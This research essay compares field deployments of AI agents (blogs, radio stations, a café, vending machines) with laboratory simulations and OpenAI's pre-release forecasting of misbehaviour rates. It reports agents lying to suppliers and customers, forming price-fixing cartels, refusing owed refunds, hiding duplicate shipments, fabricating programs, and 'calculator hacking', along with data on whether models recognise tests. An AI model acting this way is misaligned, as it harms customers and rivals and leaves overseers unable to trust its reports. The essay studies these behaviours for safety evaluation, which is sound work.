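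The blogs are a better place to look for the feedback loop. In November 2025 the staff told each agent to start one on Substack and "establish an audience". *The best lack all conviction* describes Claude Opus 4.5 faithfully answering readers' comments and private messages while most of the other agents were debugging. One reader remarked that language models "wake up mid-conversation" with every output, and several agents discussed whether they have a continuous identity. This doesn't show that readers steered them toward the subject, because AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) records that two of the Claude agents had chosen consciousness as their theme on the first day, before they had any readers.

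Claude Opus 4.5 apparently didn't need an audience to start chasing volume. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* describes the agent writing thousands of numbered "fragments" a day in late May and June, before it had a subscriber goal, and announcing milestones up to F340000 and beyond. In July 2026, according to AI Digest's *Surprise‑Lab Mirror Proofs*, the staff gave 22 agents a different goal each, and Opus 4.5's was to maximize its Substack subscribers. The count stayed near 1,900 for months, until a campaign of thousands of likes took it past 2,000. The campaign looks like the result of a popularity score corrupting the agent, but the agent later noted that its habit of chasing volume predated the goal. A laboratory could therefore look for the habit in an afternoon, using only a counter.

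Readers sometimes corrected the agents. One listed seven errors in a post, and Opus published a dated correction. Staff also intervened in May 2026, when the agents were given the goal of running their own YouTube channels and began mass-uploading videos. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) reports that a staff member stopped the mass uploads on the first day, and that the agents then began reviewing one another's videos scene by scene. A laboratory audience that only gives likes would not provide this kind of correction.

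### The radio stations before and after their launch

Andon Labs' four radio stations allow a comparison of agents before and after they had a sizable audience. Shimabukuro (2026), drawing on the company's updates, describes months in which the agents broadcast to almost nobody and often fell into repetitive patterns. The company publicized the stations on 14 May 2026, and thousands of listeners arrived, some hoping to manipulate the hosts.

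The stations' most famous behavior can't have depended much on a responding audience. The Verge's article appeared one day after the launch, and its subheading already mentioned Claude trying to incite a revolution and Gemini cheerfully describing tragedies (O'Brien, in *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can't be trusted alone*), so nearly all of this must have happened with hardly anyone listening. The behavior may still have depended on months of the agents' own output, which a short episode also lacks.

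Other behavior did need listeners. After someone paid Grok's station a dollar, the agent treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Listeners also persuaded Gemini to change languages and to play the marching song that Andon Labs later replayed in a fork. A laboratory can easily reproduce each of these requests once somebody has thought of it. The launch doesn't isolate the effect of audience size, though, because Andon Labs also gave the stations a telephone line, and calls might have changed the shows even with a small audience.

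By 7 July, the results since the launch were:

| Agent | Listening hours | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | 24 cents |
| Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | 20 cents |
| GPT | 4,300 | $586 | 14 cents |
| Grok | 2,400 | $505 | 21 cents |

Claude often acknowledged individual listeners and became warmer toward them, while GPT engaged with them less. This may be why Claude's station earned more, but people could also have tuned in to hear the agent that had called for a revolution. The audiences were small. Claude's 11,200 listening hours over 54 days average out to about nine listeners at a time, few enough for one persistent caller to have a large influence on the show.

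The money changed the agents' business decisions surprisingly little. They could write software, buy advertising and email potential sponsors, but they mostly spent their income on more songs as soon as it came in. A researcher could use a simulated station with a bank balance and a music shop to test whether they do the same with imaginary income. If they do, the habit doesn't depend on listeners, and the researcher could spend a day in simulation comparing several ways to correct it.

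### The café's launch publicity

Publicity can affect an agent even if the agent never reads it. The Stockholm café opened on 18 April 2026 with heavy press coverage, and Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* (2026) reports that it drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day. PYMNTS reports that the café took in 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks. That is 39 to 63 kronor per customer, so curious people buying little more than a coffee could account for nearly all of it.

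Most customers of the Stockholm café probably knew that an AI ran it, because a large screen showed its revenue and balance and, according to the news agency UNB, customers could call the agent on a telephone. Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) instead reports that most customers drink their coffee without knowing this, which was surely true of some passers-by.

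The publicity reaches the agent as sales. Suppose it brings 70 customers a day at first and 35 a day a month later. An agent that has noted "70 a day, the new sandwiches are popular" will order twice as much bread as it needs, and may then drop the sandwiches because sales have fallen. Its notes would have the right numbers but credit the sandwiches for customers the publicity brought. A laboratory could reproduce this by raising demand for the first two weeks, whatever the agent does, and checking how the agent explains the sales.

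The burst also makes the café's sales a poor basis for comparing Gemini and GPT as managers. Only Gemini benefited from it, so lower sales under GPT wouldn't mean that GPT was the worse manager.

### Training on applause and reading it

Laboratory work on audiences has mostly concerned training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and measured what else changed:

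| Setting | Gain | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

The harmful content increased even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so 188.6% more disinformation means nearly three times as much as before. That would be a much more serious problem if a third of the posts had contained disinformation to begin with than if one in a thousand had.

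El and Zou's experiment is good evidence about what a company risks by training on engagement, but it doesn't establish that an already trained agent will start lying because its exaggerated posts got more likes. Training changes the model's weights, so the new tendency appears in every copy and remains after someone wipes the agent's notes. An agent that spends weeks on social media and reacts in context still has the same weights. It has to see the response, connect it to something it did, and record the lesson where it will read it again. Deleting that text should remove the effect.

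Some agents exaggerate without any such encouragement. In the AI Village's 2025 campaign against poverty, Claude agents emailed charities with invented claims about partnerships. AI Digest's summary records more than 50 emails and no replies, so approval during the campaign can't have taught them to exaggerate. A short episode with an outreach task and no audience might well produce the same claims.

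Arike and colleagues' simulated investment fund comes closer to testing how agents respond to approval during a run, because agents received praise for changing goals. But most newer models hardly changed course, so they would have received little praise, and we can't tell how they would have responded to it.

A direct test would keep the model's weights fixed and have it write, say, 200 posts for simulated readers who like exaggeration. One group of agents would see the true number of likes for each post. A second would see the same numbers shuffled among the posts, and a third would see none. If exaggeration grew only in the first group, the agents would be copying what worked. If it grew equally in the first two, seeing likes would be enough to increase it, whichever posts they were attached to. Researchers would also have to decide how often the readers respond. Simulated readers who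 rate all 200 posts give an agent far more to learn from than 17 donors do, so a laboratory test could easily produce a strong feedback loop that hardly operates in a real campaign.

### Which episodes people retell

Besides influencing the agent, an audience affects which episodes researchers hear about. The Verge's subheading mentioned three of the four radio stations but not GPT's, which was comparatively restrained. AI Digest publishes the Village's "best threads of the month", which is a sensible way to interest readers in thousands of hours of logs but gives researchers a poor sample of them.

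Suppose 1% of an agent's episodes are dramatic, and people retell half of those but only one in a thousand of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 episodes, people would retell about five dramatic ones and one ordinary one, so a reader would think the agent behaved dramatically five times out of six.

Choosing field stories because they are unusual can make compression look worse than it is. Suppose there are 100 strange things an agent might do, each with a 1% chance of happening in a given run. On average one of them happens, and it becomes the famous story. If a laboratory then recreates the situation perfectly and runs it 50 times, there is a 61% chance that the behavior never appears. People who distrust short tests would wrongly blame the missing weeks or the missing audience.

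Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing what to study before they look at the highlights, for example by drawing random days from the complete log. This would turn up duller behavior, like spending every dollar on songs. Dull behavior that happens every week is also much easier to measure. The famous episodes are still worth testing when they could do serious harm, but 50 runs are too few to conclude that one of them doesn't carry over to the laboratory.

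### How much people prompted on agent-only networks

Moltbook had both problems, since people may have prompted the posts as well as chosen which ones to spread. Within days of Moltbook's opening, Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) described the conversation there as "derived from and driven by AI agents, rather than people". Li's later study of posting times, discussed above, found that none of six viral stories came from a clearly autonomous account.

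This doesn't show that humans had more influence on the viral stories than on the rest of the site. Li classed only 15.3% of the more active accounts as autonomous, so if six of these active accounts went viral at random, there would be a 37% chance (0.847⁶) that none was autonomous. Posting times are also limited evidence of who had the idea. An owner could tell an agent once to found a religion and then leave it to post every four hours, and the account would look autonomous.

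The AI Village has better records of human influence, because its staff give instructions in the public group chat. According to the AI Village FAQ, the staff usually send one message at the start of a goal and perhaps one to four more during the week. During the 2026 fundraiser, the agents spent much of their time on networks for AI agents. Tekofsky found that Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a blogging platform with 37 writers. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents on such sites were mostly talking to themselves and repeating the same things, and it noted which threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

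## Where laboratory and field results have been compared

Testing whether a behavior survives compression requires counting it the same way in the field and in the laboratory. Field runs rarely allow this. The Gemini radio station, for example, granted one request for a marching song, so there is no field rate to compare with the replays. ChatGPT, by contrast, produces enough conversations for OpenAI to measure behaviors that occur only a few times in 100,000 replies.

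### Old conversations and a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI uses those conversations to forecast what a new model will do:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior and add any to the list of behaviors to track.
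4. Have a grader model label every reply for each behavior on the list. The share of replies showing a behavior is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Using the same graders for laboratory and field results makes the comparison fairer. A grader that misses half the cases of some behavior in the laboratory will probably miss about half in the real conversations too.

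OpenAI tracked 20 behaviors in about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven of the behaviors were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

For three of the models, the researchers made the comparison in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. People were already using the model by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the forecasts were blind.

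### Forecasts and real rates

These are five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts of how often GPT-5 series models would show certain behaviors with the real rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for *calculator hacking*, in which the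 model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any method that gets the rough order right will score well on this measure, because some of these behaviors are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have given about 0.87.

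OpenAI's main preregistered test was whether the simulation would beat this assumption of no change, and it didn't. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on the overall score. That score gives the most weight to common behaviors, so it depended heavily on a few of them. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation improved the score most on lying about tools and worsened it most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

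It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the old rate for 8 of 11 behaviors. Part of this advantage comes from selecting behaviors that changed, which guarantees that a forecast of no change will be wrong. But developers most need to know about these changes, and the old rate can never predict them.

OpenAI usually tests each model on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Of 13 large changes in harmful content over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they produced no violations from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. The simulation was right in every case where the prompts were, but 13 cases are few, and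 related kinds of content may rise and fall together.

Calculator hacking shows that a simulation can reproduce a behavior without reproducing how often it occurs. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found in hindsight that a search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulated rate didn't match the real one, and the study didn't test whether the simulated and real cases had the same cause.

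### Conversation history and surroundings

A forecast can go wrong because the conversation openings are out of date or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. OpenAI separated these two causes of error with two comparisons after GPT-5.4's release.

To measure the effect of the surroundings, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations and compared the rates with those of its real replies. The model and the openings were the same, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the surroundings. To measure the effect of the openings, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated replies to openings from its own. The two effects multiply:

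forecast ÷ real rate = effect of old openings × effect of simulated surroundings

If the surroundings had been reproduced perfectly, the largest error for any behavior would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was 21 times too low, so flaws in the surroundings must have accounted for a factor of at least eight.

The simulated replies came through different software from the replies that ChatGPT's users receive. OpenAI suspects that this mismatch was the main cause, and has since fixed it. Tools are a harder problem, because what a browser returns depends on web pages that may have changed since the original conversation. Misuse of the browser is plausibly among the behaviors most sensitive to such changes, although the exact reason for the error isn't known.

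This result is encouraging for starting laboratory episodes from a saved history. GPT-5.4 continued conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2, and its rates of misbehavior changed by at most a factor of 2.5. But the two models are closely related, and a few pages of chat are easier to continue than the work of running a radio station.

For a typical behavior, the field rate varied more from week to week with the same model than it did from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation. Because the rate varies this much, a single-number forecast may not be able to do much better than being off by a factor of 1.5.

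Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old conversations from other people are evidently useful, though much less so than recent ones.

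### Whether the model can tell

OpenAI also measured simulation awareness, using GPT-5.2, in three ways:

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls the transcript a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

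The ordinary tests included coding problems, mathematics and safety scenarios. They were often easy to recognize from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. In real conversations, the false alarms mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures support Petersson's claim that a model can't tell at first that it is in a deployment fork. They apply to a single reply after a real history, before a simulator has written much of the context. Most ChatGPT requests are mundane, so the figures don't show whether a staged emergency would look real.

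### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in response to one message, and each result depends on files and services outside the conversation. Rebuilding that environment exactly is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would be dangerous because it could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI had another model make up the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. This simulator could consult four things:

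- the original session, so that a repeated command would get the original result, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge was then shown a real and a simulated continuation of a session and had to pick the real one, much as in Kissane and colleagues' realism test. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

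When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its misconduct rates were also roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. This is good evidence that simulated tools needn't distort the rates. It isn't evidence that replays can forecast a new model's rates, because the same model produced both the original sessions and the replays.

A recording of the original session helps least when the new agent acts differently from the old one. A realism score averaged over ordinary coding work may hide poor realism in the sessions that interest people who study strange behavior.

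### One reply and many weeks

The method regenerates only one turn, so it can't show how an agent behaves over a week of work or what follows from its actions on the first day. OpenAI says simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but gives no figures.

Supporters of short tests could fairly cite this remark, but extra turns could have helped little because the saved openings already include long conversations, so the sample covers late replies as well as early ones. The biggest errors came from the environment, and extra turns in the same environment would have repeated them.

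The 2.5-fold limit on errors from old openings is better evidence. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies, but once it has misbehaved in a conversation, it does so in half of its later replies. If the old model never misbehaved this way, its conversations contain no examples for the new model to copy, so the forecast will be 1 in 1,000. In real conversations of 20 replies, the rate would be 5.7 in 1,000. OpenAI's comparison of old and new openings would have detected an error that large, and it found none above 2.5-fold. So ChatGPT's conversations apparently contain little compounding of this kind, at least for the behaviors OpenAI tracked.

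Over a run of 2,000 replies with everything kept in context, the same model would misbehave in about 28% of them, and the one-reply forecast would be too low by a factor of nearly 300. A process that is hard to notice in a chat can therefore dominate a field run. OpenAI's results support compressing a chat into one reply, but they don't show whether the same method works for a weeks-long field run, such as one in a café. One test would be to forecast an agent's conduct in its second month from single replies, then from 50 simulated exchanges, and compare both forecasts with what the agent actually did.

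OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on adversarial tests for those.

### Cartels and invented quotes in simulation

Andon Labs has agents running vending machines both in simulation and in real offices, so the two sets of results seem natural to compare. The simulation has changed considerably since 2025. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page, a simulated year now takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent is told that only its final bank balance counts. In the *Arena* version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, but each is scored separately.

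The agents have no instructions to collude or lie. Petersson says the company first noticed serious misconduct with Claude Opus 4.6. In Arena, that model organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked its supplier for a price of $1.00 without success. It told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched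 the price.

Behavior varies widely between models, even between successive versions of the same one:

| Model | Price-fixing in Arena | Other reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less than earlier Claude models | No other deception reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | The only model to propose it in five games | Lied about a competing quote; planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies |
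| Claude Opus 5 | In all six games | Invented supplier bids; broke agreements with rivals; ignored refund complaints |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None; rejected the idea about 30 times | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals; wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes |

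The entry for Opus 4.8 comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, and the description of Opus 5's other conduct comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. GPT-6 Astra, which isn't in the table, never lied in Andon Labs' tests, although it made more money than any of the models listed.

Grok's policy on duplicate shipments is worth testing for drift. Once the policy is in its notes, Grok can hide the next duplicate without deciding again to be dishonest. Experimenters could delete the policy from the notes halfway through the year and see whether Grok stops hiding duplicates.

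### Seven real vending machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents running on six different models operated the machines, which had taken in more than $14,000 from over 500 users by August 2025. People tried to trick the agents several times a day at every site.

The agents' main fault was trying too hard to please. One, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The same promotion offered everything for a dollar, including a Tesla Cybertruck. When someone asked whether this was sustainable, the agent worked out that it had promised about $493,000 of goods for $40 in revenue, asked Andon Labs for advice and canceled orders. Another agent created a board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman.

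Almost all the deception that Andon Labs found was of this pleasing kind. A GPT-5 agent described a nonexistent program for filling Amazon shopping carts, including the names of its inputs, and stuck to the story when an employee threatened to shut it down. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, invented four members of a pricing team. In another exchange, it summarized a safety inspection that had never taken place. Andon Labs employees asked the questions in all three published conversations, so a laboratory could probably reproduce these fabrications in a few messages, without a vending machine.

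The agents' language also tended to become more dramatic over time, especially when they wrote to each other. At one site, an agent acting as chief executive waited more than 30 minutes for staff to process refunds by hand. In its reasoning, it wrote in capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse", and it created many meaningless notes and tasks. Despite this language, Andon Labs never saw it seize any power, and none of the agents resisted maintenance or shutdown.

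### What appeared where

| Behavior | Simulated businesses | Real machines and shops |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language while waiting for someone | Yes | Yes |
| False statements | Mostly to suppliers, for a better price | Mostly to customers, to please them |
| Price-fixing | Yes | None reported |
| Refusing refunds a customer is owed | Yes | None reported |
| Giving away stock or credit | None reported | Yes |
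| Believing an impostor | None reported | Yes |

The laboratory and field results match best in the agents' dramatic language. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent its escalating threats in the original simulation while waiting for a delivery, and the chief executive agent in the field run was waiting for refunds. Both agents were blocked by something they couldn't hurry, and each kept writing messages that set the tone for its next ones. The agents used different models, so the match shows that the behavior can occur in both settings and suggests a common cause, but it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs in either.

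Whether false statements count as a match depends on how broad the definition is. Accounts of both the simulation and the field describe deception, but only those of the simulation describe an agent inventing a rival's offer to get a discount. The closest field case may be the Stockholm café agent writing to officials under employees' names, because it also misled outsiders for the business's benefit. A laboratory that claims to have reproduced a field behavior should say which description it used, preferably one chosen before seeing the results.

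The agents running real machines gave customers far too much, while several models in the simulation refused to pay refunds they owed. Andon Labs drew on its experience with the real machines when it added refund demands to the simulation. But the simulated customers apparently still can't talk the agent into a happy hour, so the simulation leaves out what cost the agents the most in the field.

Impostors are missing from the laboratory for a similar reason. On Slack, the real agents could see only a user's display name. Some people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. This failure required a flawed chat program and people with a reason to look for the flaw. Now that the flaw is known, a laboratory could reproduce it in an hour.

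Later accounts of the shops describe failures that no simulation seems to have produced. Petersson says that when Andon Labs asked the GPT agent at the Stockholm café to justify its opening hours, the agent analyzed past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. This failure, at least, could be tested with a spreadsheet of sales and one question.

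### Why the comparison is weak

A change of model alone could explain any difference in the table. The 2025 report describes agents running on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, while Andon Labs noticed the cartels and invented quotes in models released months later. Cartel behavior also varies by model, since Opus 5 joined cartels in every game and Opus 5.5 joined none.

The agents also had different opportunities. The real machines stood in separate offices, so their agents had no nearby competitor to fix prices with. Staff handled refunds by hand, and a person had to approve each final purchase. One agent wrote an email to MIT about licensing language-processing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a million dollars, but human reviewers blocked it. Fortune reports that workers at the San Francisco store are formally employed by Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, so an agent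 could not have withheld their wages to improve its balance.

Andon Labs was also less likely to notice some kinds of misconduct in the field. Its monitoring models read short, overlapping stretches of each agent's messages and often couldn't check whether a statement was true. They could easily spot talk of a nuclear apocalypse, but catching an invented price quote requires knowing what the other supplier really charged, which can be looked up in the simulation.

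The San Francisco store offers a better comparison because Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 have apparently both run it, and both have also been through the simulation. In the simulation, Opus 4.7 fixed prices and lied about refunds. Andon Labs could check every price the store's agent quoted to a supplier against the store's records, using the same definition of a lie as in the simulation. If Opus 4.7 invented quotes in both places, the behavior would have carried over to the store with the same model. If it did so only in the simulation, Andon Labs could fork the store and have the agent deal with a simulated supplier who is willing to bargain. If the agent then invented quotes, that would suggest the real store had offered too few chances to haggle. If it didn't, something in the store's history or instructions would seem to have kept it honest.

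### The pairs so far

Only the first five rows of this table have both a laboratory rate and a field rate. The people in the customer-service row were paid participants, not real customers.

| Behavior | Feature it seems to depend on | Laboratory version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 | Surroundings, especially the browser tool | Replayed ChatGPT conversations | Still occurs, though OpenAI checked this only in hindsight |
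| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 | The same | The same | Still occurs; forecast rate 21 times too low |
| Lying about tools, GPT-5.4 | Not tested | The same | Rate survives: forecast 198, real 207 per 100,000 |
| Misconduct in coding sessions, GPT-5.4 | Files and tool results | Replayed sessions with simulated tools | Rates roughly survive |
| Completing customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 | Counterparties | Language models playing the customers | Rate too high: up to 77.8%, against 63.6% with people |
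| Playing a Nazi marching song | A listener's request; the role of memory is untested | Deployment fork of the radio station | Still occurs; no field rate; cause unclear |
| Recommending a late worker's dismissal | Memory, and prompting by staff | Replays with seven models | Still occurs; varies by model |
| Dramatic language while waiting | Drift within the agent's own messages | Original simulated vending business | Occurs in both; perhaps the same cause |
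| Giving away stock and credit | Customers who bargain and share tricks | Vending-Bench 2, where customers can't bargain | Not reproduced; some models refuse refunds instead |
| Inventing a rival's offer | Suppliers who bargain | Vending-Bench 2 | Frequent in simulation; no published check of field records |
| Price-fixing | Competing agents at the same location | Arena | Frequent for some models; the real machines had no rivals nearby |
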